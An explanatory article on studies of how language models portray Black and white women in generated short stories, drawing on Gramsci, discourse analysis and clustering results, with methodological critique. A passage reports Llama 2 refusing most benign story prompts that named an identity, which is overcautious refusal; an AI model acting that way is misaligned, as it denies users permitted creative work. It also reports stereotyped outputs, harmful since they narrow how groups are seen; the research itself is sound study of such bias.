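# Hegemonic discourse in language models: how repeated portrayals of a group can crowd out the others

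## Discourse, hegemony and how a language model writes

Large language models, such as those behind chatbots like ChatGPT, are computer programs that produce text. People use them to write short stories, among other things. Researchers who ask them for many stories about one social group have found that the same few plots recur. Some discourse analysts, who study how language and social power affect each other, argue that this repetition can narrow how people imagine the group.

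Two stories that language models wrote in 2024 illustrate the pattern. In one, everyone knows Ana, a Black woman, for her strength and determination, which she has from ancestors who faced slavery and oppression with great courage. In the other, Emily, who is white, decides she no longer wants to work in an office. She studies fine arts, sells her paintings in a local gallery and begins to feel like a complete person. Bonil, Hashiguti and colleagues (2025) collected both for *Yet another algorithmic bias* by asking models in Portuguese for a short story about a Black woman or a white woman. The Brazilian model Sabiá-2 wrote Ana's story, and Meta's LLaMa 3 wrote Emily's. Similar characters appear in other studies. For *Marked Personas* (2023), researchers had an older OpenAI model imagine a Black woman, and in one result she describes her descent from "a long line of warrior women". In Bonil,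 Gondim and colleagues' *Clustering Discourses*, a restless Sophia leaves a stable career and finds her purpose in art.

Either story is fine on its own, since women like Ana and women like Emily both exist. But if nearly every story about a Black woman were like Ana's, and nearly every story about a white woman like Emily's, a pupil who asked for a story about a Black woman to imitate would get another one about ancestors. A Black accountant who quits to paint boats, with no thought of her grandmother, might begin to seem an odd choice of heroine, or an attempt to make a point.

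### Some terms

In this field, a discourse is a patterned way of speaking about a subject that makes some statements easy to say and others hard to say or hear. People often describe cancer as a battle, for example, and obituaries describe those who die of it as having lost. If a patient says that she isn't fighting anything, and that she just turns up for treatment and then watches television, her meaning is clear, but her friends may hear that she has given up. No rule forbids her from saying this, but the usual way of talking about cancer makes it harder for others to understand. Bonil and colleagues accordingly use "discourse" to mean both the words and the conditions under which a person can say something.

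A representation is a portrayal of a person, group or thing, and it always shows some aspects and leaves out others. A harbour town's brochure might use an honest photograph of real fishermen mending nets, although most residents work in offices. Analysts call a portrayal crystallised when it has recurred until its form is fixed and people reuse it without thinking, like the librarian with a finger to her lips. Representations also give people roles or standpoints, called discursive positions. In a hospital drama, for example, the doctor explains and the patient describes the pain. Ana has the position of a fighter who carries a people's history, and Emily has the position of a seeker.

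Essentialising a group means treating a trait or a history as what its members fundamentally are. "She's German, she'll be on time" is a mild, complimentary example. Calling Ana strong is also a compliment, but the story presents her strength as inherited rather than learned. Bonil and colleagues warn that analysts who list the recurring traits in such stories may also end up presenting identities as fixed.

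Linguists call a group marked when speakers name it as a special case, and unmarked when it is the default that needs no naming. For example, people say "male nurse" but seldom "female nurse". A personal name can also mark someone as belonging to a group. In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) ask whose ways of knowing chatbots treat as "the unmarked norm". They gave four chatbots the same unfinished sentence about someone getting out of bed, changing only the name. The continuations for "Nompilo Tshuma" mentioned a poor area and a family's sacrifices, while those for "Schalk", an Afrikaner man's name, mentioned a bursary and an engineering society. The two names differ in gender as well as race, so this comparison alone cannot show which difference mattered. McKenna and Tshuma call their small study suggestive rather than definitive.

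The prompts behind Ana and Emily work differently, because both specify race. Emily's prompt includes the phrase "a white woman", though fiction often leaves a white character's race unstated. Her story is therefore not quite what a model would produce if asked only for a story about a woman.

### Hegemony

Discourse analysts take the idea of hegemony from Antonio Gramsci (1891–1937), a leader of the Italian Communist Party. Mussolini's government arrested him in November 1926, and he filled about 3,000 pages of notebooks in detention between 1929 and 1935. In them he asked why capitalist states in the West could survive economic crises that communists had expected to topple them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci*, he answered that these states ruled by consent as well as by force. They used schools, churches, newspapers and private associations to win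 over groups that might have turned hostile, and the dominant class gave up some of its immediate interests to keep those groups' support.

In *The Intellectuals* (1949), Gramsci called this consent "spontaneous" (his quotation marks) and traced it to the prestige that the dominant group gains from its place in production. The state backs this consent with coercion, which it can use against people who withhold consent and at times when consent fails generally.

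Consent works through what Gramsci called common sense, the loose stock of beliefs, part folklore and part religion, that ordinary people accept as eternal truths. He used the term for these beliefs rather than for sound practical judgement, and he worried that they invited resignation. In his notes on philosophy, he listed language first among the places where everyone's "spontaneous philosophy" is found, since words bring notions and concepts with them. This is somewhat relevant to programs that learn from text.

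Gramsci also thought that common sense had a healthy core, which he called good sense, and that people often hold beliefs their own conduct contradicts. Both give a critic somewhere to start. In *Antonio Gramsci*, Acaroglu and colleagues (2022) describe consent as a field of struggle for power as well as the fabric of social reality. Whoever holds hegemony in this sense has to maintain it, and rivals can weaken it.

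Later writers extended the word from classes to ways of speaking. A hegemonic discourse is one so widely accepted that it passes for common sense and rival accounts seem odd or partisan. A discourse can be common without being hegemonic. Most detective novels have a murder in them, and one about a stolen bicycle would be unusual, but no reader would accuse its author of pushing an agenda. In a town where "family" ordinarily means a married man and woman with children, however, a picture book about a boy with two mothers may strike parents as political even if it only describes breakfast. Hegemony shows in how people react to the rival account. The hegemonic view itself can go unstated, because people rarely bother to say what everybody assumes. Even a lopsided count of storylines therefore cannot establish hegemony without some evidence about readers.

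Propaganda also differs from hegemony in that it has an author with a purpose. Hegemony does not need one, and the consent involved may be sincere. Pierce, in *Hegemony After Hegemony, pt. 1*, points to Gramsci's model case, the Jacobins of the French Revolution. They led the urban working classes through a real alliance and a common project, so their followers' consent was not "manufactured" in Noam Chomsky's sense. A company that ordered its model to write every Black woman as an heir of struggle would be making propaganda, but the pattern in Ana's story could arise without such an order.

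### Two schools of discourse analysis

Critical discourse analysis is the study of how texts express, sustain or contest relations of power. It grew out of work by Roger Fowler and others at the University of East Anglia in the 1970s. In *Critical Discourse Analysis*, van Dijk (2015) observes that most of its many varieties deal with how particular features of text or talk help to reproduce social dominance. Norman Fairclough, of Lancaster University, examines the wording of a text, then how people produce, distribute and read it, and then the wider social practice it belongs to. Gramsci's term "hegemony" came into this work early; Fairclough's *Critical Discourse Analysis* (1995) includes an essay on discourse, change and hegemony. Ruth Wodak collects sample texts on a topic systematically and traces how the discourses in them relate to one another.

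Teun van Dijk's version bears most directly on repeated stories because it describes what repetition does. In *Discourse and Cognition in Society*, van Dijk argues that discourse can affect society only through people's minds. Someone who reads a news report forms a mental model of the event. From many such models, the reader abstracts a general picture of the people involved, and others in the reader's group come to share it. This is more likely when the reader repeatedly encounters similar models, finds them plausible, trusts their source, already holds beliefs with the same structure, or belongs to a group whose interests the picture serves.

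The condition about repetition needs to be applied with some care to generated text, because a user who asks for one story encounters Ana's ancestors only once, while a researcher who collects dozens encounters them repeatedly. The user's other encounters have to come from further requests or from the surrounding culture.

Van Dijk also describes power in terms closer to propaganda than Gramsci does. He defines dominance as an abuse of social power, and writes of "mind control" and manufacturing consent. In his account, elites use their privileged access to newspapers, schools and courts to pursue their interests.

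According to Bonil and colleagues, Michel Pêcheux (1938–1983), a French philosopher and linguist who studied under the Marxist Louis Althusser, held that words have no meaning on their own but acquire it within a discursive formation. This is a system of rules, knowledge and practices that determines what people can say and who has the authority to say it. In his view, speakers take up positions that the formation offers, often without noticing, so what they say is only partly their own.

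This makes the French school easier to apply to a machine, which has no class interest and need not intend anything. It also makes readers easier to overlook, because an analyst can describe the position that a story assigns to Ana without finding out whether any reader believed it. Van Dijk's theory, by contrast, requires the analyst to consider what happens in the reader's mind.

The main study of model stories, the one that produced Ana and Emily, uses the French school, together with ideas from critical applied linguistics and decolonial thought. The French approach has a history at the University of Campinas, where Bonil and Hashiguti work. Eni Orlandi, who translated Pêcheux into Portuguese and brought his approach to Brazil, taught there.

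### How a model writes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text before the process repeats. A story of several hundred words takes at least several hundred draws, and each one changes the probabilities for those that follow. For example, once "ancestors" appears, "courage" and "struggle" become more likely.

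Suppose, with invented figures, that after "Emily left her job to" a model gives "paint" a probability of 60 per cent, "travel" 30 and "teach" 10. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens these odds. The model first computes a score *z* for each token, and at temperature *T* the probability of token *i* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At *T* = 1 the figures stay as they are. At 0.5 they become roughly 78, 20 and 2, and at 2 they become 47, 33 and 19. As *T* approaches zero, Emily always paints.

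Many systems add a cut-off, top-p, which keeps only the likeliest tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen total. For the 2,100 stories in *Clustering Discourses*, Bonil and colleagues ran a small Llama model at a temperature of 0.8 with top-p at 0.9. On the invented figures, that temperature gives "paint" about 65 per cent, "travel" 28 and "teach" 7. "Paint" and "travel" together pass 90 per cent, so the software discards "teach", and the share of stories in which Emily teaches falls from one in ten to none. Ordinary settings can therefore remove rarer plots, though they are not the reason "paint" was the likeliest to begin with.

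That lead comes from training. Developers take a large body of text and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model with only this training is called a base model, and its probabilities reflect what people have tended to write, and about whom. Given a request for a story, it may just as easily continue with another writing exercise. Post-training, on instructions and on human or automated preferences, turns it into an assistant that answers the request, but also changes which stories are likely. Assistants wrote the stories about Ana and Emily, so we can't infer directly from their plots what the original text contained.

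Scholars disagree about what a model acquires in this way. McKenna and Tshuma adopt the description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which string together likely text without understanding it. Lakel (2025), in *From LLM to LDM*, thinks this undervalues the training text, which millions of people wrote from particular places in society. Lakel argues that a program that can predict the next token across all of this text has picked up genres, ways of framing an argument and discursive positions, and should be called a "large discourse model". Lakel presents this as a theory, with hypotheses still to test. The argument about repeated stories is compatible with both views, since in each the output follows patterns in what people have written.

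Bonil and colleagues argue that language models repeat the same few portrayals of a group so regularly that the repetition indicates a hegemonic discourse. Such entrenched portrayals limit the social imagination (the range of lives and roles that people can readily picture for the group) and make other accounts harder to accept. Each portrayal may be true of some real women, but it does harm when people take it for the truth about all of them, leaving no other position from which to describe them.

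## The argument from repeated stories to hegemonic discourse

The argument grew out of a school exercise. Schoolchildren were increasingly using chatbots, and short stories were on the syllabus, so Bonil and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a story about a bank robbery, without mentioning race. When they asked what the characters might look like, ChatGPT described three men with dark or tanned skin and a light-skinned woman whose appearance would "contrast with criminal activity". The researchers thought this linked light skin with innocence, and they designed a larger study in which they specified the heroine's race in the request.

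### The 82 stories

*Yet another algorithmic bias* (August 2025) examines 82 short stories written by language models. The researchers asked every model for a story about a Black woman or a white woman. OpenAI's GPT models wrote 38 of the stories, the Sabiá models 30 and the LLaMA models 14. There are 48 stories in Portuguese and 34 in English. The researchers used the public chat pages, as a pupil would, so they could neither see nor set the models' temperature.

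The article counts seven model versions. Its introduction lists three versions of Sabiá and two of GPT, but a footnote lists two of Sabiá and three of GPT. The third GPT in the footnote is GPT-4o with Canvas, an editing window that opens beside the chat, so it is hardly a separate model.

One analyst read the stories in five stages, and colleagues checked the interpretations. The stories about Black women had three recurring themes: ancestry, inspiration and resilience. Ancestry appears in almost all of these stories. It gives one heroine, Ana, her strength. Another, Amara, remembers her grandmother saying that "our roots go deep", and later speaks for the generations before her and those to come. In the inspiration theme, the heroine sets an example for others. Yara leaves a legacy of capoeira in Salvador, and a heroine in a GPT-4 story knows that she is writing "her own story of struggle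 and resistance" for her children and grandchildren. Resilience usually means standing up to racism. When a group of white people insult Ana and throw stones as she walks home from work, she answers them with her head held high.

The stories about white women had two linked themes: self-discovery with a new beginning, and belonging. In a common plot, a tired professional leaves a busy city for the coast or the countryside, where she often takes up art. In one story, Emma is out in nature and feels "a sense of belonging, not just to this place, but to herself". The two themes overlap so much that the article illustrates both with the same lines about a small seaside town.

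Grandmothers appear in both sets of stories. Amara gathers her courage and feels her grandmother beside her at every step. Eleanor, who is white, leaves a library in the snow with a letter about a love her grandmother had kept secret. Eleanor's grandmother is one woman with a private past, whereas Amara's connects her to a people.

The pattern varied somewhat by model and language. Sabiá and LLaMA repeated subjects and plots more obviously than GPT did. In English, GPT-4o often set its stories about Black women in Africa. The Portuguese stories seldom made an explicit connection to Africa, and Sabiá's contained more Brazilian elements.

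### From regularity to harm

Bonil and colleagues move from these stories to social harm in a short passage that comes down to five premises:

1. Different models regularly portray Black women through ancestry, collective responsibility and resilience, and white women through self-discovery, individuality and starting over.
2. Either portrayal may be valid and match the lives of real women.
3. Such regularity indicates a hegemonic discourse in the models, one that essentialises racial identities and leaves no room for social change or individual agency.
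4. Fixed meanings limit who people can imagine Black and white women to be, and affect whether other stories about them seem legitimate.
5. Uncritical use of the stories does harm when these portrayals become the truth, meaning "the only discursive positions from which these subjects are represented".

The study tests the regularity (premise 1) and part of the claim about validity (premise 2). The other three premises come from theory.

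The evidence that the stories repeat the same themes is decent but imprecise, because the article gives no count of stories per theme, only phrases such as "almost all" and "most". It acknowledges that the corpus is small, that the models date from 2023 and 2024, and that other analysts might read the same stories differently. An earlier study, *Marked Personas*, found something similar in English. It analysed 30 stories that OpenAI models wrote for each of 15 groups. Words such as "determined" and "worked hard" were typical of stories about marked groups, especially women of colour. For the unmarked groups, the only distinctive words apart from explicit descriptors were "town" and "shop".

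Bonil and colleagues did not collect stories by human writers, and they do not list this as a limitation. A class of Brazilian pupils given the same request might also have written about ancestors. That result would support the idea that the discourse is widespread in society but weaken any claim that models narrow the range of portrayals further. *Marked Personas* did compare models with people, though it used self-descriptions rather than stories. The models' descriptions contained more words from lists of racial stereotypes than the descriptions people wrote for the same prompt.

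On validity, the close reading shows that both portrayals are sympathetic. The narrator mocks neither Ana nor Emily in the quoted passages, although other characters insult Ana. The researchers did not compare the plots with real women's lives, and they say only that the portrayals "may" correspond to them, which few people would dispute.

It is harder to show that these repeated stories reflect a hegemonic discourse. Bonil and colleagues infer that the models all reproduce a wider Western way of speaking about race, because they come from different companies and have different training data. But companies collect much of their text from the same public web, so agreement between their models is less surprising than it looks. This doesn't refute the inference, since a discourse that appears throughout the public web is roughly what Bonil and colleagues have in mind.

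Another objection is that the request invites the pattern. This can explain some of the emphasis on race, since someone who specifies a Black woman presumably has a reason, and a model might respond by making race the subject. But it can't easily explain why the emphasis fell on one group, because the researchers specified race for the white women too, and those stories were mostly about galleries and the sea. One exception is Sabiá-2's story about Clara, a white heroine who reflects that everyone has their own history and beauty regardless of skin colour.

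This asymmetry is good evidence of a patterned way of writing but weaker evidence of hegemony, which also depends on whether readers find the rival account odd. The researchers did not ask any readers. Their claim about the effect on imagination (premise 4) comes from their theory of language, which holds that discourse constructs social reality as well as describing it.

The last premise depends on what else people read and watch. If novels or television also show Black heroines who quit their jobs to paint, the models' stories are not the only portrayals available. The word "only" is also too strong for the 82 stories themselves, since the article says "almost all" and "most".

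### The 2,100 stories

In *Clustering Discourses* (September 2025), Bonil and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 2,100 stories, about 25 times as many as in the first study. One small model, Llama 3.2-3B, wrote all of them in Portuguese. The first study had suggested that the names models chose for their heroines affected the plots, so for half of the new stories the researchers supplied the name themselves, using the most popular one from each of 105 countries. For each name, they requested five stories about a Black woman and five about a white woman. The other 1,050 requests gave no name.

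A program called an encoder turned each story into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that texts with similar content got similar lists. The researchers then trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort items into categories, to predict from these lists whether a story was about a Black or a white woman. Guessing would be right half the time. The classifiers' average accuracy was 94.89 per cent, and the best reached 100 per cent.

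This result does not establish that the plots differ, because the classifiers may have picked up the wording of the request instead. Bonil and colleagues do not report removing racial words from the stories before running the classifiers, and terms such as "Black woman" and "skin" were frequent in the stories about Black women. *Marked Personas* removed names, pronouns and explicit references to race or gender, and its classifiers still identified the group with 96 per cent accuracy for GPT-4 and 92 per cent for GPT-3.5. However, those texts were self-descriptions with many references to hair and skin, which can reveal a character's race without naming it.

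Even a classifier that perfectly separated stories about two groups would not show that either group's stories were narrow. A program might separate stories set in Norway from stories set in Kenya by mentions of snow, even if the plots in both sets varied widely.

The next step comes closer to examining plot. The researchers used DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups items with many close neighbours and treats the rest as outliers. It found three clusters.

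| Cluster | Black women | White women | Typical story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social overcoming | 98% | 2% | A woman overcomes poverty or racism, often becoming a doctor, teacher or community leader |
| Ancestral myth | 100% | 0% | A queen, healer or priestess saves her community by magic or ritual |
| Self-realisation | 2% | 98% | A restless woman finds her purpose, often through art or love |
| Outliers | 53% | 47% | None identified |

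The researchers closely read 18 stories, choosing from each cluster the three closest on average to the others and the three furthest away. In one, a Black Queen who controls the weather drives off an invading army with storms and fires. In another, Aisha wins her community's love and proves that one person can make a difference. The few white heroines in the social-overcoming cluster also tend to face structural obstacles, so that plot isn't exclusive to one race.

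None of the 18 stories was an outlier. The article gives each cluster's make-up in percentages but not its size, so readers can't tell how many stories fell outside the three plots. If any of the 2,100 stories is about a Black accountant who takes up painting, it is probably an outlier or among the 2 per cent of the self-realisation cluster with Black heroines. That 2 per cent shows that even this small model did not write Black women only as fighters and queens.

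The clusters also seem to conflict with both studies' claim that the stories about white women are more varied. Black women dominate two clusters, one realistic and one magical, while the white women's stories form a single cluster about finding oneself, so by a simple count of clusters, the stories about Black women are more varied.

Bonil and colleagues could reply that Aisha and the Black Queen have the same role, since both are strong on behalf of a community. They do argue that these stories centre on resilience alone. But one could equally say that every white heroine in the third cluster is looking for herself, whether through love or painting. The number of clusters cannot show which group's stories are more alike, because it depends partly on the algorithm's settings and a single cluster can be broad or tight. A better test would compare the average distance between stories within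 each group, or count distinct plots, but the article reports neither.

The white women's stories look even narrower when compared with men's. McKenna and Tshuma, who used names rather than racial labels, treat a rich inner life as a restriction on female characters. In their stories, Jacobus imagines working on solar projects in five years and running his own company in ten. Jean, whose name is ambiguous in gender and race, plans free workshops for township families and promises to stay at the family table. McKenna and Tshuma describe the contrast as "who has a future and who has a feeling". Bonil and colleagues requested only stories about women, so their design could not show whether Emily's self-discovery is a freedom or another stock role.

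It is also somewhat unclear what they would accept as a good result. They write that models should produce "equivalent textual outputs regardless of the protagonist's racial identity", while keeping a plurality of plots. Read literally, this means that no classifier should do better than chance at telling the two groups' stories apart, so race could not affect any heroine's life. A more plausible reading is that the same range of plots should be open to both groups. Some Black heroines could still face racism, and others could have quite different problems.

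### Representational memory

Both studies explain the repetition using representational memory, a concept from Simone Hashiguti, one of their authors. It is the store of earlier portrayals that shapes what people expect of a particular kind of body. "Memory" here means a history of ways of speaking rather than one person's recollections.

Hashiguti (2012), in *Um corpo na fotografia do jornal* ("A body in the newspaper photograph"), gives an example from earlier research on Brazilians of Japanese descent. People tend to identify them as Japanese rather than Brazilian because of their features. They then expect these Brazilians to talk and move like Japanese people, and so take their speech and gestures to be Japanese even when anyone in Brazil might talk or move that way.

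The article is about a 2009 front-page photograph of a dead or wounded person in a supermarket trolley. Hashiguti was horrified, which she attributes to seeing a human body in a place for disposable goods. She argues that if bodies always turned up in trolleys, the shock would wear off. In her account, repetition makes a meaning ordinary and keeps a discourse going. By the same reasoning, an unusual heroine would stop seeming unusual once readers had met enough women like her.

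The concept of representational memory needs some adjustment before it fits a language model. Hashiguti describes viewers who see a body and bring a history to it, whereas a model receives the words "a Black woman" and computes probabilities. Bonil and colleagues write of representational memory "in algorithms", but later say that models have "no memory, and no interpretation". These statements are compatible if the memory lies in what people have written and the model's numbers preserve the patterns in that writing.

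The concept is also close to circular as an explanation. The main evidence for the memory is the repetition in the stories, which the memory is supposed to explain. To avoid this, the researchers would need separate evidence, such as a comparison between the stories and the models' training text.

### The strong Black woman

Ana and Aisha resemble a figure that American researchers call the Strong Black Woman. In *Are characteristics associated with strong Black womanhood linked to depression*, Erving, Frazier and Davidson-Turner (2024) describe the idea behind this figure, that Black women have supernatural strength in adversity and should help others without complaint, even to their own detriment. Cheryl Woods-Giscombé and colleagues developed a related framework, the superwoman schema, which has five parts: obligations to look strong, to suppress emotion and to help others even to one's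 own detriment; resistance to being vulnerable; and a drive to succeed with limited resources.

Those obligations help explain how praise, like insult, can confine people. Suppose a hospital gives its hardest shifts to a nurse because everybody admires how well she copes. If she asks for a lighter week, her colleagues may be surprised or even disappointed. It is more awkward for her to dispute their praise than it would be to dispute an insult. In *The Consequence of the Cape*, a study of stress and Black women's health, a participant called Sara describes a similar pressure: "Having on the cape means doing everything". She adds that a woman may neglect her own health to save everyone else.

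Admiration can also make the hardship seem normal. *Marked Personas* calls this the myth of resilience. It argues that when people expect Black women to be strong, they pay less attention to the conditions that require so much strength.

Many Black women nevertheless value the ideal. According to *Superwoman schema and metabolic syndrome in Black adolescent girls*, women have described it as a means of survival that protects their self-worth and helps their families and communities thrive. These accounts give some support to the claim that the portrayal matches real lives. *Contextualizing Help-Seeking Attitudes and Help-Seeking Intention*, a study of Black college women, summarises earlier research that linked some parts of the schema to anxiety and depression, and others to resilience and pride.

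Erving and colleagues found a similar split among 1,217 Black American women aged 50 and over. They used survey questions on related traits rather than measuring belief in the ideal. Women with a stronger sense of control over their lives had fewer depressive symptoms, while women who kept their anger in had more. Demands from children or a spouse were also linked to more symptoms, but demands from friends were not. The data describe each woman at only one time, so they can't show which came first, and depression may itself lead people to hide their anger.

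This research concerns expectations that women meet in their families and at work, mostly in the United States. None of it tests whether reading stories like Ana's adds to the pressure. But it makes the worry about flattering portrayals more concrete, because it identifies a harm that a woman might suffer if people held her to the portrayal.

Bonil and colleagues object to how rarely Black heroines get the comfortable, introspective lives that white heroines have. They say they do not object to stories of Black empowerment. They would accept a story in which Ana inherits her grandmother's courage, as long as other stories let her inherit a beach house and think about what she wants to do.

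## What discourse analysis can show about generated text

The claim that models repeatedly portray Black women as heirs of a struggle depends largely on one person's reading of 82 stories. Linguists argued about whether to trust such readings long before chatbots existed. This section first explains how the reading works and what it picks up that a word-counting program would miss.

### One passage through five layers

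Bonil and colleagues divide their method into five layers. They do not publish notes on each layer, but a passage about Ana comes up often enough in their article for readers to follow it. In the passage, which Sabiá-2 wrote in Portuguese, white people throw stones at Ana, "believing that their racial superiority gave them the right" to be violent, and she answers with "words of power and resistance".

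In the first layer, the analyst reads the whole corpus and notes early impressions. At this point the attack is just one of many scenes in which a heroine withstands something.

In the second, the analyst extracts discursive sequences, defined as stretches of text that are longer than a sentence and have a coherent theme. The attack on Ana fits this definition, but some other extracts do not, including the title of a chat with GPT-4, "Black Woman Inspires Hope".

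The third layer compares the extracts across stories, models and languages. In one of GPT-4o's English stories, Mama Amina gives a woman a pouch of ground cinnamon and admires her for "still standing". This extract describes no attack and shares almost no vocabulary with the one in which Ana is attacked. A reader can still see that both praise a woman for enduring, and the article classifies both as resilience.

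The fourth layer produces reference sequences as benchmarks for each theme. The article describes them as a synthesis of the earlier extracts, but those it prints are quoted verbatim from single stories. The attack on Ana appears twice, once as an extract and once as the reference sequence for resilience, so a stoning represents a theme that also includes the cinnamon example. Since the article does not say how many heroines face violence, readers may overestimate how common such scenes are.

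The fifth layer connects the reference sequences to history and power. Bonil and colleagues look for "resonance", the way an idea gains force as it recurs across texts and settings. They link Ana's story to a way of sorting people by race that took shape in the eighteenth century. They also object that the phrase "their racial superiority" has no distancing word, such as "supposedly".

A word count would record one "racial" and one "superiority" both in this passage and in a sentence in which Ana laughs at the myth of racial superiority. A program that scored tone might rate the scene as uplifting because it contains "pride" and "power". A program also couldn't detect that "supposedly" was missing unless somebody had already thought to look for it.

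The objection depends on what linguists call a presupposition. The sentence presents the attackers' right to be violent as something they believe, but it takes their superiority for granted. If a man pushes to the front of a queue, believing that his illness gives him the right, most readers will assume that he is ill. If he believes that his magical powers give him the right, they won't assume that he has magical powers. Whether readers accept a presupposition depends partly on what they already think possible. Many will attribute the idea of superiority to the attackers, whom the narrator has just called arrogant and prejudiced. Bonil and colleagues are right that the wording leaves room for the false idea, but they go too far when they write that it "corroborates" it.

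Close reading also turns up something they do not discuss. The passage tells us that Ana's words were powerful, but not what they were.

The models of the time were poor at this kind of analysis. When the researchers asked GPT-4o whether a story called *The Journey of Amina* contained any bias, it flagged the word "Atlantic" on the grounds that some readers might not know that coast.

### Who does what in a story

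Reading for roles can also reveal differences that counting words misses, as Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2024) found in *We Don’t Talk About That*. They generated about 20,000 texts with two models from 2023, Meta's Llama 2 in English and AI Sweden's GPT-SW3 in Swedish. For 2,700 of the Swedish texts, they specified a black, white or Arab main character. They searched these texts for the Swedish words for "hit", "pistol", "knife" and "weapon", and found similar numbers of violent stories for all three groups.

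The researchers found the difference when they read the stories to see who attacked whom. They set aside stories that explicitly made both parties the same race. In the rest, the main character was the attacker in 86 per cent of the stories about black people, 69 per cent of those about Arabs and 65 per cent of those about white people. The other party was identified as black in 64 per cent of the violent stories about white people. The samples were fairly small, with 93 stories about black people, 93 about white people and 45 about Arabs. The researchers had also listed the words most exclusive to each group, but they learned little from reading the texts that contained them.

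To study gender, the researchers used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that often occur together. For each language, it picked out the 25 texts most strongly associated with each gender (women, men and nonbinary people), 150 texts in all. They asked the same questions about each text's settings, descriptions of people, repeated narratives and stereotypes.

The English texts often described women as anxious. Trans women feared harassment or rejection, while other women worried about things like a presentation at work. A count of the word "anxious" would not have shown this difference. In Swedish, 9 of the 25 texts about women described them as scared, often of the dark or of being alone, and 11 of the 25 texts about men mentioned their jobs.

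The Swedish results are somewhat more reliable than the English ones. When the researchers retrained the English topic model, the topics changed, and they seemed to depend more on the subject of the prompt than on the gender of the character. For example, most of the English texts associated with men were about weddings and parties. Devinney and colleagues warn that some of these associations may be accidental.

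Devinney and colleagues also studied which prompts Llama 2 refused. It fully or partly refused 55 per cent of the prompts that specified an identity, but only 4 per cent of those about "someone" or "a person". It refused 92 per cent of prompts about "a white Christian" and 10 per cent of those about "a man". They argue that the refusals make some identities look risky to mention. Counting refusals helped more than close reading, since any one refusal might look like ordinary caution. They add that later models, with different training, may behave differently.

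*Dismantling the Discursive Representation of Women in AI-Generated Life-Changing Narratives* (Sudajit-apa, 2025) combines counting and reading on a smaller scale. It examines 40 articles, about 26,000 words in total, that GPT-3.5 wrote for women's magazines. The most common noun was "journey", just ahead of "woman". Sudajit-apa then used a concordance, which lists every occurrence of a word with the words around it.

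The concordance showed that "create" was less active than it sounds. Women in the articles created things like "a tapestry of resilience", but the text did not explain how, much as Ana's words of power went unquoted. Women were both the subject and the object of "empower", with strong women helping weak ones. Men never helped, which a list of frequent words could not have shown.

The prompts explain some of this. One asked for an article about the actress Angela Bassett, "who has been through life struggles", so it is not surprising that the result was about overcoming them. The prompt does less to explain why no men helped. Sudajit-apa based the prompts on real magazine articles but counted words only in the generated ones, so we can't tell whether the magazines' own writers mention men more often or journeys less often.

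### Whose discourse is it?

Critical discourse analysts usually connect a text to a speaker who has interests. Gillings, Kohn and Mautner (2024), in *The rise of large language models*, give the example of newspaper articles about poverty. An analyst can find out who wrote an article, which party the newspaper favours and who owns it, and then ask whose interests the wording serves. A generated article about poverty has no author to look up. Gillings, Kohn and Mautner compare an ordinary collection of texts to labelled items in a storage cupboard, and a model's output to what comes out of a food blender.

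The phrase about racial superiority shows the difficulty. Sabiá-2 might have learned it from novels that condemn racism, from history textbooks or from racists. These sources would suggest different things about whose discourse the phrase is, and readers cannot tell from the story which of them mattered.

Gillings and colleagues suggest broadening the idea of context to include the training data, the later fine-tuning and the user's prompt. This broader context explains some features of generated text better than others. Llama 2's refusals can be traced fairly directly to Meta, which trained the model to avoid unsafe answers. Devinney and colleagues also suggest Flashback, a large discussion forum with permissive rules, as a possible source of the racial slurs in some Swedish stories, because it is part of GPT-SW3's training data. They did not trace any particular sentence to the forum.

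Bonil and colleagues avoid this problem, because the French school does not require a speaker with interests. They hold that a generated text gains meaning only when people read it. But this makes it harder for them to say who is responsible for the pattern, which critical analysts generally want to know.

### Objections to the method

The applied linguist Henry Widdowson complained in 1995 that in Norman Fairclough's work "interpretation in support of belief takes precedence over analysis in support of theory". Stubbs (1997), who quotes this in *Whorf's Children*, thinks many of the critical analysts' observations are correct but need better evidence.

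One of Stubbs's main criticisms of critical discourse analysis is that its reasoning is circular. Analysts accept that nobody can read an ideology mechanically off the words of a text, so they must supply some of the meaning from their own knowledge. They may then present that meaning as something they found. They also tend to infer people's beliefs from the way people talk, and then claim that the talk shaped the beliefs. Stubbs argues that they need separate evidence of what people believe to avoid this circularity.

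Stubbs also repeats an old joke by Sharrock and Anderson, that critical linguists look for something in the wrong place and then suggest that someone is hiding it. The same could be said of the complaint about the missing "supposedly". Stubbs recommends comparing a text with the norms of the language, and he cites a study of the words "ethnic", "racial" and "tribal" in about 140 million words of text. Researchers could likewise search Portuguese fiction for *superioridade racial* and see how often writers add *suposta* ("supposed") when they report a racist's beliefs. If novelists usually leave it out, its absence from Ana's story means little.

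Selective quotation is an easier problem to fix. Bonil and colleagues read every story but print only about twenty excerpts, so readers have to trust that these are typical. In their later, larger study, they used a distance measure to choose the stories for close reading, which left less room to pick convenient ones. The Swedish and English study used a topic model in a similar way, but it selected the most strongly gendered texts, which are not typical. A program can group stories, but the analyst still has to interpret what each group means.

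Critics also object that these analysts begin from a political commitment. Bonil and colleagues write, "Our bias is explicit", and argue that no research is neutral. Stubbs answers this kind of defence by arguing that if every text serves some interest, the analysis does too, and that admitting this does not solve the problem.

It matters more whether the analysts could have found that they were wrong. Bonil and colleagues report that they expected the short story's open form to let the models write varied plots, so they did not simply find what they had predicted. But they count the white heroines' repeated fresh starts as freedom, so it isn't clear what kind of repetition in those stories would have changed their minds.

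Stubbs also asks whether different analysts would reach the same results. Bonil and colleagues reject exact replication as a test of their work. They cite Maxwell (1992), who argued that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from data and not to the method, and Grieve (2021), who argued that linguistic studies may fail to replicate because social situations vary. This defence is reasonable if someone requests new stories and gets different ones, since models change and sampling is random, but it is weaker if a second analyst reads the same 82 stories and reaches different results, because the stories will not have changed.

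The researchers checked the main analyst's interpretations by discussing them in a team of linguists and computer scientists. This can catch an eccentric reading, but colleagues who have already heard an interpretation are not independent judges of it. A stricter check would have two people label the stories separately and then measure how often their labels agree.

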